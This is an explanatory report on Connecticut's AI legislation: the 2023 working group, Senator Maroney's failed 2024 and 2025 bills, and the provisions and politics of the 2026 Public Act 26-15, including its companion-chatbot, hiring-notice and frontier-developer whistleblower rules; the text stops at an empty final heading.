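# Connecticut's Artificial Intelligence Working Group and Senator James Maroney's AI bills

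## How did Connecticut come to study AI, and what did its working group recommend?

Connecticut's legislature created the Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Working Group in 2023 as a temporary body to study how the state's government should use AI, and how far the state should regulate companies that build AI systems or use them on other people. The group met from September 2023 to January 2024. State Senator James Maroney, a Democrat from Milford, co-chaired it and wrote the bills that followed. His first broad AI bill, SB 2, passed the state Senate in 2024, and a weaker version passed there in 2025, but the House voted on neither. A narrower bill, SB 5, became law in May 2026 as Public Act 26-15.

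### A part-time legislature

Connecticut's legislature, the General Assembly, sits from January to early June in odd-numbered years and from February to early May in even-numbered years. The 2024 session ran from 7 February to 8 May, according to Hartford Business Journal's *Connecticut moving toward state regulation of AI use in private industry*. A bill fails if it has not passed both chambers by the last day, and its sponsor has to start again the next year. Bill numbering also restarts, so SB 2 of 2024 and SB 2 of 2025 are separate bills.

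Senators and representatives sit together on joint committees, each of which has a Senate chair and a House chair. Maroney is the Senate chair of the General Law Committee, which handles consumer protection and has been the first committee to consider his AI bills.

A legislative session of three to five months leaves little time to learn a technical subject and pass a law about it. A working group lets legislators learn between sessions, alongside outside experts. It can hear evidence and make recommendations, but it cannot enact laws, and no one has to follow its advice. Connecticut's group had to report to the General Law Committee by 1 February 2024 and then dissolve.

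### The privacy law that came first

Maroney came to AI through data privacy. In 2022 the legislature passed his Connecticut Data Privacy Act, which took effect in July 2023 and covers companies that handle the personal data of large numbers of residents. Residents can see, correct, delete or get a copy of the data these companies hold on them. They can also refuse to let a company sell their data or use it for targeted advertising or certain kinds of profiling.

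Profiling means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person, such as their finances, health or reliability. Under the 2022 text, residents could opt out of profiling used for "solely automated" decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as decisions about loans or housing. A company with a human reviewer at the end of the process could argue that its decisions were not "solely" automated and that the rule did not apply. The act also requires companies to write an assessment before they do profiling that carries a foreseeable risk of unfair treatment. This requirement resembles the impact assessments that Maroney later tried to write into AI law.

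Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and individuals cannot sue under it. Until the end of 2024, he had to give a company sixty days to fix a violation, if it could be fixed, before going to court. The rules on hiring software in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) are enforced in much the same way and also include a sixty-day period for fixing violations.

Maroney based the privacy bill on laws that Virginia and Colorado had passed in 2021, and he negotiated the wording with industry, so a company already preparing for those two laws found little new in it. He later used the same method for AI. Lawmakers amended the privacy act in 2025 with Public Act 25-113. According to the nonprofit news site CT Mirror, the amendment requires companies that collect sensitive data to tell consumers if they use personal data to train large language models, and it lets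 people question automated decisions about matters such as housing, insurance and jobs.

### Public Act 23-16

Connecticut's first AI law dealt with the state's own agencies, and part of the push for it came from outside the legislature. In 2022 the Connecticut Council on Freedom of Information and a Yale Law School clinic studied how agencies used automated systems to make decisions about residents. They found that agencies had begun to use such tools without telling the public whether the tools were developed properly or fairly, according to Route Fifty's *Governor Paves the Way for an 'AI Bill of Rights'* (2023).

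Maroney responded with SB 1103. An early draft, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Substitute Bill No. 1103* (2023), would have created a standing Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board. The final text dropped the board and set up the temporary working group. The House passed the bill unanimously on 30 May 2023, and Governor Ned Lamont approved it on 7 June. Mahdavi and Ferguson, in *Connecticut takes a first stab at regulating government use of AI*, called Connecticut the first state to regulate its government's use of AI.

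The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence, Automated Decision-Making and Personal Data Privacy* (2023), or Public Act 23-16, starts from a very broad definition. AI includes any set of techniques "designed to approximate a cognitive task", which takes in a good deal of ordinary software. The duties then come in order:

- By 31 December 2023, and every year after that, the Department of Administrative Services must list every AI system in use at a state agency and post the list on the state's open data portal. Each entry gives the system's name and vendor, what it does, whether it makes or informs decisions, and whether it went through an impact assessment before the agency started to use it.
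- By 1 February 2024 the Office of Policy and Management, the governor's budget and policy agency, had to publish rules for buying, using and checking these systems.
- From that same date no agency may start using an AI system without an impact assessment. The agency has to satisfy itself that the system will not unlawfully discriminate, or fall unlawfully harder on one group than another, by race, age, disability or any of a long list of other traits.

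The judicial branch has similar duties. Another clause has required businesses since 1 October 2023 to promise, in any contract they sign with the state, to obey the Data Privacy Act.

Agencies largely oversee their own compliance with these duties. Each agency carries out its own assessment, and its head decides, "in such agency head's discretion", whether a system will discriminate. The Department of Administrative Services must keep checking systems once they are running, but the act contains no penalty for an agency that skips the assessment. The executive branch produced an inventory for 2023 and a policy framework dated 1 February 2024, the last day the act allowed. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), a brief from the legislature's research office, links to both.

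### Who sat on the group

Lawmakers gave the working group four jobs. The first was to recommend good practice for AI in state government, and the second was to comment on the new rules from the Office of Policy and Management. The third was to assess the White House's "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights", a non-binding federal document, and advise whether Connecticut should regulate private companies on that model or adopt its own bill of rights. Finally, the group could recommend any other AI legislation it saw fit.

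News reports describe a 21-member group, which matches the ten voting and eleven nonvoting seats in the act, but the group's own report lists 19 names.

The act gave industry four of the working group's ten votes. Legislative leaders had to appoint one person from companies that develop AI, one from companies that use it, and one from a trade association for each of those two groups. They also appointed two academics. The governor chose two members of the Connecticut Academy of Science and Engineering, a body of experts that advises the state, and the two chairs of the General Law Committee chose one person each. The act reserved no voting seat for a union, a consumer group or a civil-rights organisation, though either chair could have chosen someone from one. State officials, including the attorney general, the treasurer and the chief data officer, were nonvoting members.

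The legislators in the group, including Maroney, who co-chaired it, could not vote. Half of the voting members made a quorum and a majority of those present carried a motion, so three votes could in principle have been enough to adopt a recommendation. The act had named the two committee chairs and the academy's executive director as chairs of the group, but the report names only two chairs, Maroney and Nick Donofrio, a retired IBM executive.

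The group held seven meetings, totaling more than 20 hours, and heard from more than 20 speakers. The meetings were informative, but they were a thin basis for deciding how a state should regulate an industry. At the first one, US Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut admitted to a lack of knowledge that most legislators shared. "I don't know how these AI algorithms work," he said, according to CT Mirror's (2024) account of the group's 255-page final report. The members started from a framework for federal AI law that Blumenthal had drawn up with Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, but that Congress had not passed.

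### What the members agreed on

The working group's recommendations cover government use, workforce and regulation. Those on government use came first and were the vaguest. The members encouraged agencies to do more with AI and named promising areas, including health care, language processing and law enforcement, but CT Mirror found no specific policy proposals in this group of recommendations.

On the workforce, the working group recommended that the state help AI businesses grow, starting with health care, defence and finance, and help all businesses go digital. It said the state should consider giving researchers and companies access to more powerful computing. It also recommended adding AI to existing job-training programmes, working with colleges on certificates for small businesses and their employees, training teachers, and offering residents online courses in how to use AI, including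 how to use it responsibly.

The regulatory recommendations were more of a mixture:

- Any Connecticut law should align with the relevant global standard, which at that point meant the European Union's AI Act.
- The state should act against deepfakes, meaning realistic fake images, video or audio of real people, both in elections and in sexual images made without consent.
- Those who create and distribute AI models should answer for content that people make with them.
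- Scientific research for the common good should be exempt from regulation. Open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, could also be exempt if they meet transparency requirements.
- AI businesses should have a single point of contact in the Department of Economic and Community Development.
- A permanent advisory committee should bring together business, education and government.

Some of these recommendations are in tension. The most far-reaching one, making creators answerable for content, is hard to reconcile with an exemption for open-source models, whose creators have the least control over how people use them. It is also unclear how a state could align with the EU's AI Act, a long regulation with its own enforcement system, in a three-month session.

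The co-chairs also advised lawmakers to use existing law first. This advice has some merit, because Connecticut's discrimination statutes already apply to employers and landlords whether or not software helped with a decision. The 2026 act builds on this by providing that using such software is no defence to a complaint of discrimination at work.

### The missing item

The group met on 29 January 2024, three days before its deadline. The agenda listed "Require Impact Assessments" under additional items for discussion, but the final recommendations do not include it.

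The 2024 bill depended on requiring companies to assess the AI systems they use for serious decisions about people, much as Public Act 23-16 already required of state agencies. The experts the state convened did not jointly endorse extending that requirement to businesses.

The omission shows at most that the members had not agreed, which falls short of a rejection, and they may have run out of time. By the spring, business groups had noticed the gap between the report and the bill. The Connecticut Business and Industry Association, the state's main business lobby, wrote in CBIA's *Public, Industry Debate Sweeping AI Bill* (2024) that the bill held "many, but not all" of the consensus items, and that the working group had failed to reach consensus on some matters. The association had an interest in saying so, but the agenda and the final list support its claim on impact assessments. CBIA's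 *Committee Approves Amended Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2024) repeated the "many, but not all" line after Maroney's own committee, the General Law Committee, unanimously approved an amended bill.

Maroney and 21 other senators proposed the bill on the first day of the session, six days after the group's deadline, so the drafting probably overlapped with the group's last meetings. Maroney told CT Mirror that legislators would have to "come back and tweak it every year."

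### Deepfakes and the advisory committee

The 2024 bill, which failed, would have banned deceptive AI media in elections and the sharing of fake intimate images. In 2025 lawmakers passed the ban on sharing fake intimate images as part of the state budget bill. Since 1 October 2025 it has been a crime in Connecticut to share a "synthetically created" intimate image of someone without that person's consent. The wording does not mention AI, so it can also cover images made with older editing tools.

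President Trump had already signed the federal Take It Down Act in May 2025, which made it a crime nationwide to share intimate deepfakes without consent. Connecticut's law covers only intimate images, whereas New Hampshire's covers any deepfake that damages a reputation, including a political candidate's, as CT Mirror pointed out.

The proposal for a permanent advisory committee has been less successful. It appeared as a board in the 2023 draft and as a recommendation in 2024. In 2026, the statement of purpose for SB 5, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety*, again listed a Connecticut Technology Advisory Board, along with another AI working group.

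### The AI Academy

The least controversial recommendation, online courses for residents, has gone furthest. The 2024 bill included a "Connecticut Citizens AI Academy", which the state would have run with nonprofits. The public radio station WSHU's *CT AI Academy to expand following high demand* (2025) explains that lawmakers funded the academy even though the bill failed. It opened in January 2025 at Charter Oak State College, the state's public online college, in partnership with Google. Lamont still opposed Maroney's regulation but could agree to training programmes, and CT Mirror reported that the two appeared together at the opening.

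The academy offers about a month of free introductory training in generative AI, which produces text and images, according to Connecticut Public's *CT launches free AI academy to address workforce demands* (2025). Google supplies most of the curriculum as videos and exercises, and the college's professors have added their own material. Those who finish get a Google AI Essentials badge for their LinkedIn profiles.

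Demand was high from the start. NewDEAL Leaders' *Connecticut Senator James Maroney Launches Free AI Training Program*, from a network of state and local politicians, reports 1,600 enrolments in the first week. By September 2025, Charter Oak State College had told WSHU that about 2,000 people had taken the course or registered for the next one, and the college itself also reported about 2,000 participants that year. Enrolment probably slowed after the first week because places were short, since the college said that each class filled up soon after enrolment opened. By March 2026, Charter Oak State College (2026) counted more than 3,500 people who had completed the course, or roughly one in a thousand of the state's 3.6 million residents. Completions are a stricter measure than registrations, so the growth is real.

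The 2025 budget bill gave the academy $500,000. WSHU reports both $500,000 and $1 million over two years, which are consistent if $500,000 is the annual amount. The same bill put $25,000 into AI training at the Boys and Girls Club in Milford, Maroney's home town, and $75,000 into pilots at three other clubs. The college planned to spend its share on certificates for particular industries and a partly online academy for teenagers.

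In March 2026 it announced a larger expansion with the Business-Higher Education Forum, a network of company and college leaders, and Axim Collaborative, a nonprofit that Harvard and MIT founded. The new courses are for small businesses and school districts, and more than 100 business and college leaders helped shape the first ones. The partners aim to reach 10,000 learners over five years, but they also plan to take the model outside Connecticut, so some of those learners may live elsewhere.

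The academy ran for more than a year on funding and a partnership, without a law establishing it. Maroney's 2025 bill would have required the state's Board of Regents for Higher Education to establish a "Connecticut AI Academy", according to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). That bill failed too. The 2026 act included the academy again, and the state's housing and labor departments and the Secretary of the State must now direct residents to it, according to Inside Investigator's *Connecticut officials creating another AI training program for workers*.

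The published figures don't show whether the course has helped anyone get or keep a job, though Governor Lamont claimed that "Nobody's going to lose their job over AI." Lockhart (2026) reports in *CT redoubles efforts to equip workforce for AI economy* that the governor's office counted more than 11,000 job openings since August 2024 in which employers explicitly asked for AI knowledge, 40% more than the year before. It is unclear whether a month of introductory videos meets that demand.

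A second programme may test that better. In 2026 Connecticut joined Arkansas, Maryland and Utah as a partner of RAISE US, an organisation that former US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb founded to retrain workers. It has raised about $500 million and hopes to judge its programmes by the jobs they create, whereas Charter Oak has so far counted learners. Lockhart found that Connecticut was still working out what its pilot would be in July 2026.

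## What did the 2024 and 2025 bills require, and what became law in 2026?

Maroney's 2024 bill would have required companies to look for discrimination in the AI systems they built or used for serious decisions about people. In May 2025, the Senate cut this duty from that year's bill before passing the rest. The 2026 act does not impose the duty on private companies. It mainly requires notices and sets rules for particular products, such as AI companions and social media feeds.

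### The 2024 bill

The General Law Committee approved a full substitute text on 12 March 2024, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy (2024). Three definitions in that text, the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024), set its reach:

- A consequential decision was one with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on a resident's access to, or the cost or terms of, such things as a job, education, a loan, housing, insurance, health care or an essential government service.
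- A high-risk AI system was one that a company had specifically developed and marketed, or substantially modified, to make a consequential decision or to be a controlling factor in making one.
- Algorithmic discrimination was any condition in which an AI system materially increased the risk of unjustified treatment or impact that disfavoured people because of a protected trait. The traits included limited English and reproductive health as well as race, sex, age and disability.

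The definition of discrimination was broad. It required only an increased risk of harm, not actual harm, and it used the word "unjustified", which is looser than "unlawful". Companies could still use AI to test their own systems for bias or to widen a pool of applicants.

From 1 July 2025, the bill would have required developers to use reasonable care to protect residents from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Reasonable care is a vague standard, so a court would have presumed that a developer had met it if the developer had followed the section's more specific rules, unless the state could show otherwise.

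Those rules mostly required documentation. A developer had to tell its customers a high-risk system's purpose and limits, the type of data used to train it, and how the developer had tested it and dealt with bias. It also had to give customers the information they needed for an impact assessment and publish a summary of its high-risk systems. If it learned that a system had probably caused discrimination, it had ninety days to inform the state and its known customers.

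Deployers of high-risk systems had the same duty of reasonable care, and more work to do:

- set up a risk-management programme, taking account of a recognised framework such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency
- complete an impact assessment of each system, and another within ninety days of any substantial modification
- review each system at least once a year for discrimination
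- tell people that the system was making or controlling a decision about them, what it was for and, in plain language, how it worked
- publish a summary of the systems in use, and notify the state within ninety days of discovering discrimination.

Companies would have kept impact assessments in their own files. The state could have demanded one only if it was relevant to an investigation, and the public could not have obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. Small businesses were not exempt, although they could have had a simpler risk programme.

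Another set of duties, starting in January 2026, applied to general-purpose models, the large models that other companies build products on. Developers of these models had to document training and testing, adopt a copyright policy and publish a detailed summary of the training content. These requirements closely track the EU's AI Act, which the working group had recommended as a reference point. Open-source models with published parameters were generally exempt.

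Developers had to build a machine-readable mark into synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio or video that AI produces or manipulates, and deployers had to tell consumers that the content was synthetic. Art and satire needed only a discreet label, and text on public affairs needed none if a human editor took responsibility for it. Other exemptions covered supervised scientific research, testing before release, and systems approved by the Food and Drug Administration.

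The attorney general and the consumer protection commissioner would have enforced the bill, with a role for the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state's civil-rights agency. Individuals could not have sued under it. In the first year, the state would have had to allow sixty days to fix any violation that could be fixed. A company would also have had a defence if it followed a framework such as NIST's, found the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review, and fixed it within sixty days.

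### What changed before the 2024 vote

The committee had already removed the most demanding part of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An earlier draft, dated 21 February, required developers of generative AI to use reasonable care against a long list of harms, including emotional and reputational injury, invasion of privacy and infringement of intellectual property. Developers also had to write impact assessments of generative systems. General-purpose models had to reach "appropriate levels" of safety, interpretability and corrigibility (roughly, openness to correction) throughout their life.

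The March substitute replaced nearly all of this with documentation requirements. This made the bill much weaker but easier to comply with, because a company can tell much more easily whether it has described how it trained a model than whether it has taken enough care to protect every user from emotional injury.

The definition of a high-risk system both widened and narrowed. The February text covered any system that made or controlled a consequential decision once in use. The March text covered only systems that someone had built and sold, or modified, for that purpose. An employer that sorted CVs with a general chatbot would have fallen under the February text but probably not the March one.

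The Senate amended the bill on 17 April and sent it to another committee. CBIA's *Senate Refers Amended AI Bill to Judiciary Committee* (2024) reported that the regulatory framework was intact and still used a "controlling factor" test. According to CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation*, the definition that passed a week later covered any system that, once in use, made a consequential decision or was "a substantial factor" in one. This changed the test again, since "substantial" is a lower bar than "controlling", and dropped the requirement that someone had marketed the system for such decisions. Although the bill had lost many duties since February, the Senate's version probably covered more high-risk systems than the committee's had.

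### The 2025 bill

Maroney's 2025 bill started as a revision of the 2024 framework, with duties from 1 October 2026. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), dated 9 April, describes similar requirements for reasonable care, developer documentation, risk programmes, impact assessments and annual reviews. It also describes several concessions. Companies had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it affected at least 1,000 consumers. A company that only built someone else's system into its own product counted as an "integrator", with lighter duties. A deployer could shift much of its work to the developer by contract.

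The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) now defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact". Companies would therefore have had to guard against outcomes that discrimination law already prohibited, rather than a new category of unjustified ones.

Under another concession, which could have mattered more, an AI output did not count as a substantial factor if a person had meaningfully considered the data behind it and had the authority to change it. As with the "solely automated" wording in the privacy law, a company could have tried to avoid the rules by adding a human reviewer.

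In return, people gained rights that were not in the March 2024 text. After an adverse decision, the deployer had to state the main reasons and let the person see and correct the data. The person could also appeal if the decision rested on inaccurate data, and a human had to review the appeal where technically feasible.

The Senate then cut most of the framework, leaving no requirement that companies check whether their software discriminated. Maroney had filed an amendment to *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that still defined algorithmic discrimination in its opening lines. The Senate adopted a different, bipartisan amendment, Amendment A, and passed the bill on 14 May. According to the research office's second *OLR Bill Analysis* (2025), Amendment A removed the reasonable care requirement, the separate duties on developers, integrators and deployers, the rules for general-purpose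 models and the labelling of synthetic content.

Businesses still had to disclose when a consumer was dealing with an AI system, unless that was obvious. Deployers of high-risk systems still had to notify people before a consequential decision about them and, if the decision was unfavorable, give reasons and offer correction and an appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce these provisions. The list of consequential decisions no longer included insurance or health care.

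As in 2024, the Senate reduced the duties and widened the test for who had them. Under Amendment A (Connecticut General Assembly, 2025), a factor was substantial if an AI system generated it, it assisted in the decision and it was "capable of altering the outcome". The amendment removed the exception for human reviewers. CBIA complained in *Senate Amends AI Bill, But Concerns Remain* (2025) that it also removed every exemption except the one for health-privacy law, so every business would have to comply. The official analysis lists one more exemption, for work under federal contracts, but the complaint is otherwise fair.

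Amendment A also replaced a working regulatory sandbox with a plan for one. A sandbox lets companies test a product for a limited time under lighter rules. The amendment also added a requirement that employers say whether mass layoffs were connected to AI. Both provisions returned in 2026.

### The 2026 act, part by part

The Connecticut General Assembly's official text of the 2026 act ends with "Approved May 27, 2026", although some law firms say Lamont signed it on 29 May. The act requires risk assessments only from state agencies, though law firms have disagreed about whether it requires them at all. Since 1 October 2026, an agency that buys AI technology has had to complete an impact assessment and publish it at least sixty days before using the system. This improves on the 2023 law, under which agencies largely checked themselves, because outsiders can now read the assessment.

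The act's 39 sections start at different times, and they differ in who can enforce them.

| Part of the act | Duties start | Enforcer | Can individuals sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of paid AI subscriptions | 1 October 2026 | Attorney general only | No |
| Whistleblowers at frontier developers | 1 October 2026; anonymous channel by 1 January 2027 | Attorney general | No express bar |
| Provenance data | 1 October 2026 | Attorney general only | No |
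| Layoff notices | 1 October 2026 | None named | Not addressed |
| AI companions, all users | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only | No |
| AI companions, minors | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only | No express bar |
| Sandbox plan | 1 July 2027 | None needed | Not applicable |
| Employment tools | 1 October 2027 | Attorney general only | No |
| Minors' social media | 1 January 2028 | Not reserved to the attorney general | Possibly |

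Some entries are uncertain because the act's wording varies. The act clearly rules out private suits where it makes a violation an unfair trade practice, reserves enforcement to the attorney general and bars individuals from suing under the state law on such practices. The rules on minors' use of AI companions reserve enforcement to the attorney general but lack the rest of this wording, so a private suit would probably fail. The rules on minors' social media neither reserve enforcement to the attorney general nor bar individual suits, so a family that could show a financial loss might have a case, unless a court decides that legislators meant to rule out such suits.

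The act defines AI companions as systems that converse in a humanlike way and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The definition excludes ordinary customer-service bots, smart speakers and game characters that stick to the game. Operators must use evidence-based methods to detect clear signs that a user is at risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent violence. The companion must then refer the user to help, including the 988 crisis line, and must not encourage the harm. Operators must publish this protocol.

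The companion must never claim to be human. If a reasonable user might think it is human, the operator must also provide a notice at the start of the day's first conversation, then at least once an hour for minors and every three hours for adults during continuous use. An operator can skip the reminders by keeping a written notice on screen throughout.

If an operator knows or has reason to believe that a user is under 18, it must take measures to prevent sexual or romantic interaction, encouragement of disordered eating, and listed manipulative techniques, such as simulating loneliness or guilt when a child tries to end a conversation. The companion rules don't require operators to check anyone's age, so these protections will depend heavily on what counts as "reason to believe".

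Companies whose public image, audio or video generators have more than a million monthly users must embed provenance data showing that AI made or materially altered the content. They have to do this only as far as is commercially and technically reasonable. The requirement is much narrower than the 2024 labelling rules. It doesn't cover text or business-to-business products, and it doesn't require deployers to tell consumers anything.

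**Subscriptions and layoffs.** Before charging a customer, companies that sell AI subscriptions must disclose usage limits and whether they can cut back features. Employers that file the federally required notice of a mass layoff must tell the state's Labor Department whether the layoff is related to "artificial intelligence or another technological change". That wording doesn't require them to say whether the technology was AI, though the Labor Commissioner designs the form and could ask for more detail.

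From 2028, social media platforms need parental consent before showing a minor a feed based on the minor's data or past behaviour. By default, minors are limited to one hour a day of these feeds and get no notifications about them between 9 p.m. and 8 a.m. Platforms must use reasonable methods to determine a user's age, but if those methods fail, they must presume the user is an adult unless they actually know otherwise. When a user first opens the platform each day, a health warning must fill at least three-quarters of the screen for thirty seconds, unless the platform has reasonably determined that the user is an adult.

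The sandbox is still only a plan, with recommendations due by 1 January 2028. Officials must also look into a shared sandbox with other states. In a separate pilot, up to five independent organisations will check AI models against safety standards. A company could use a favourable result as evidence if someone sued it for injury or property damage, but not against the attorney general. A new working group, this time with two seats for unions, must report by 1 February 2027 and propose legislation on general-purpose models.

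### Whistleblowers at frontier developers

Section 2 is the only part of the act that deals with catastrophic harm from the most powerful models. It applies to any company doing business in Connecticut that trains, or intends to train, a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total.

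The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model either giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A cyberattack in which a criminal closely supervises the model therefore falls outside the definition.

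A frontier developer must not have any policy or contract that lets it punish employees for activity protected by the state's general whistleblower law. Staff responsible for managing the most serious risks get further protection if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activity poses a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. Other employees who discover the same danger have only the general protection.

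Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must also set up an anonymous reporting channel by 1 January 2027. They must update the reporting employee on any investigation and share reports at least quarterly with directors and officers, except any who are accused in them.

A developer has duties if it has started, or intends to start, even one training run above the 10^26 threshold for computing power.

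However, the act defines catastrophic risk in terms of harm from a "frontier model" and never defines that term. If a court took it to mean a model above 10^26 operations, safety staff who reported a danger from a smaller model could lose their special protection, even if that model was among the most capable in the world. Section 2 would not apply at all to a developer whose models all needed less computing power than that.

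The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, which is too small to deter a developer with $500 million in revenue, the level at which the anonymous channel becomes compulsory. The attorney general can also seek a court order, which stays in force during an appeal, and recover legal costs if the state wins. For a large developer, the order and the publicity would matter far more than the fine. Section 2 doesn't require developers to test their models, publish safety plans or report incidents to the state, so its usefulness depends on employees being willing to speak up.

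### One job applicant under three texts

Suppose a warehouse company in Bridgeport buys software to rank 200 applicants for a supervisor's job and interviews only the top 20. A 58-year-old woman ranks 140th and hears nothing more.

Under the March 2024 text, the software would have been high-risk because its maker sold it for hiring and its ranking decided who got an interview. The company would have had to tell the applicant that it was using the software, why, and how the human and automated parts worked together. It would not have had to give her reasons for the rejection or offer an appeal. It would also have needed a risk programme, an impact assessment and an annual check for discrimination. The company would not have had to send these to the state automatically, but it would have had to report any discrimination it found, and the attorney general could have asked for the assessment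 during an investigation.

The 2025 bill, as the Senate passed it, would have given the job applicant more rights, but the company would have had no duty to assess the software or report anything to the state. She would have received a notice before the decision and, after it, the main reasons, the software's role, and the type and source of the data. If the software had recorded her ten years of experience as one, she could have corrected the error and appealed, but she could not have appealed if it had marked her down for a career break she had taken, because the data were accurate.

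Under the 2026 act, if the company puts the software into use on or after 1 October 2027, it must send her a written notice before it decides. The notice must give the software's trade name and purpose, the nature of the decision, contact details, and the kinds of personal data the software uses, where the data come from and how the software will assess them. The trade name requirement is new and could help a lawyer connect complaints about the same product at different employers. But the act gives her no right to reasons, correction or an appeal, and the company doesn't have to give the state an assessment or report. The software's maker must give the company the information it needs for the notice, or can agree by contract to take over the duty. If the company breaks these rules before the end of 2027, the attorney general may, but need not, give it sixty days to fix the violation.

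If she suspects age discrimination, she can still complain under existing state employment law. The company cannot defend itself by blaming the software. The civil-rights commission or a court may consider whether the company tested for bias, how well and how recently it did so, and how it responded to the results. This gives employers a reason to run the checks that the 2024 bill would have required. But she would have to suspect discrimination first, and the notice won't include where she ranked or how other older applicants fared.

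## Why did the bill fail twice and then pass?

The 2024 and 2025 bills failed because Governor Lamont threatened to veto them and Matt Ritter, the Speaker of the House, then declined to call a vote. SB 5 passed in 2026 after Maroney and Lamont agreed on a bill that required less of ordinary employers and included some of Lamont's own proposals. All three men are Democrats, and their party controlled both chambers throughout.

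| Bill | Senate | House | Governor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 2 (2024) | 24–12, 24 April | No vote | Said he would veto it |
| SB 2 (2025) | 32–4, 14 May | No vote | Threatened a veto |
| SB 5 (2026) | 32–4, 21 April | 131–17, 1 May | Signed it, 27 May |

The Senate margin was the same in 2025 and 2026, so the explanation has to lie with the House and the governor.

### How the 2024 bill died

The Senate's 2024 vote split exactly along party lines. It came as a surprise because Lamont had not accepted a compromise Maroney offered him two days earlier. According to Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections*, Ritter had already warned Maroney that he was unlikely to call the bill for a vote unless it dealt with the administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed those sections, which set out the duties of private companies, but not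 by enough.

The bill went onto the House calendar on 25 April, but the House never voted on it. The Speaker decides which bills on that calendar come to a vote, and he can spare the governor a veto by holding a bill back. Lamont generally disliked threatening vetoes, but this time Speaker Ritter wanted an explicit threat: "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill.'" Lamont made the threat in the last days of the session, and on 7 May Maroney conceded that the bill would not advance, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024) reported. The session ended the next day, with no veto for legislators to override.

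*Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) describes Lamont's objections to the bill. He thought it was too much too soon, and he didn't want "50 states each doing their own thing", with Connecticut going first. He suggested working with other governors instead. He also feared that AI start-ups would settle in Georgia or Texas. The state's Department of Economic and Community Development had also opposed the bill at a public hearing, warning about its effect on young companies.

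Senate Republicans mostly argued that the bill was premature. The minority leader, Stephen Harding, warned of unintended consequences and complained of being rushed. The complaint was fair, since Maroney had spent the previous two weeks rewriting the text. Democrats replied that the harm had already started. Senator Saud Anwar, a physician, said insurers were using algorithms to deny medical claims within a second of filing.

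The technology industry was divided. Microsoft and IBM supported the bill, and Maroney said Google had moved from opposed to neutral. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,000 mostly small and mid-sized companies, opposed it. According to CBIA, the trade group TechNet asked lawmakers to hold the first seven sections until the next session. The Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote to the committee to "raise concerns" (CCIA, 2024).

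### Would companies have left?

The fear that start-ups would move to Texas does not fit the way the bill worked, because a company could not have escaped its duties by moving. The duties protected Connecticut residents, so a developer in Austin that sold hiring software to a Hartford insurer would have had the same duties as a developer in Hartford. In the letter that Lazzaro quotes, the Consumer Technology Association complained that the obligations "would reach far beyond Connecticut".

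The better version of Lamont's argument is that a vendor could have avoided the bill's requirements by refusing to sell in Connecticut. Daniel O'Keefe, his economic development commissioner, pointed out in 2025 that the state has only 1% of the US population, according to CT Mirror. A vendor that stayed out would lose little revenue, but local employers would no longer have access to its product.

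But neither man is reported to have named a company that planned to leave or to stop selling. O'Keefe's evidence, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *Joint Favorable Report* (2025), was historical cases in which attempts to ban a technology hurt the economy, but SB 2 banned no AI technology. Microsoft and IBM's support is not much better evidence for the other side, because companies of that size can afford compliance staff and a start-up often can't. By mid-2025 Texas had passed rules for private companies' use of AI, which made it a weaker example of a place companies could move to avoid regulation.

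### Who would have paid?

The Connecticut Business and Industry Association (CBIA) focused on small employers. By the time the Senate voted in 2024, the bill exempted deployers with fewer than 50 full-time staff if they did not train the system on their own data. CBIA argued that even an employer that bought hiring software off the shelf and used it "without modification" would probably lose the exemption, because the software would need fine-tuning on the employer's data.

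These two claims contradict each other, since fine-tuning is a modification. The association was more convincing when it pointed out that the bill never defined "training", so a small company that uploaded its past job advertisements would not have known whether it was still exempt. A company with 60 employees had no exemption and would have had to give every rejected applicant the main reasons for the decision, the source of the data and a chance to appeal.

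In 2025 the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, estimated that compliance would cost about $224 million. This is the only statewide figure for business costs in the Connecticut General Assembly's summary of that year's testimony. The estimate was based on the committee's draft, before the Senate's cuts, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the version that reached the House. Legislative staff estimated that implementation would cost $3 million or more in the next budget year, according to Government Technology.

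Some small companies disagreed that the burden would be heavy. Matthew Wallace, who runs the Connecticut simulation company VRSim, told the committee that the bill kept costs down by requiring tests only for bias, and that his company already budgeted for testing AI. Rock Vitale, founder of the AI consultancy Easie, also supported the bill but asked for a small-business exemption. CBIA, a leading critic of the bill, asked for the same exemption, so the problem is probably real, and lawmakers can fix it without giving up the rest of the bill.

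The American Staffing Association objected that its members could not notify everyone whose CV their software had screened. It also asked lawmakers to accept a pop-up notice on a website, which suggests that the problem was partly the form of the notice.

### The 2025 compromise

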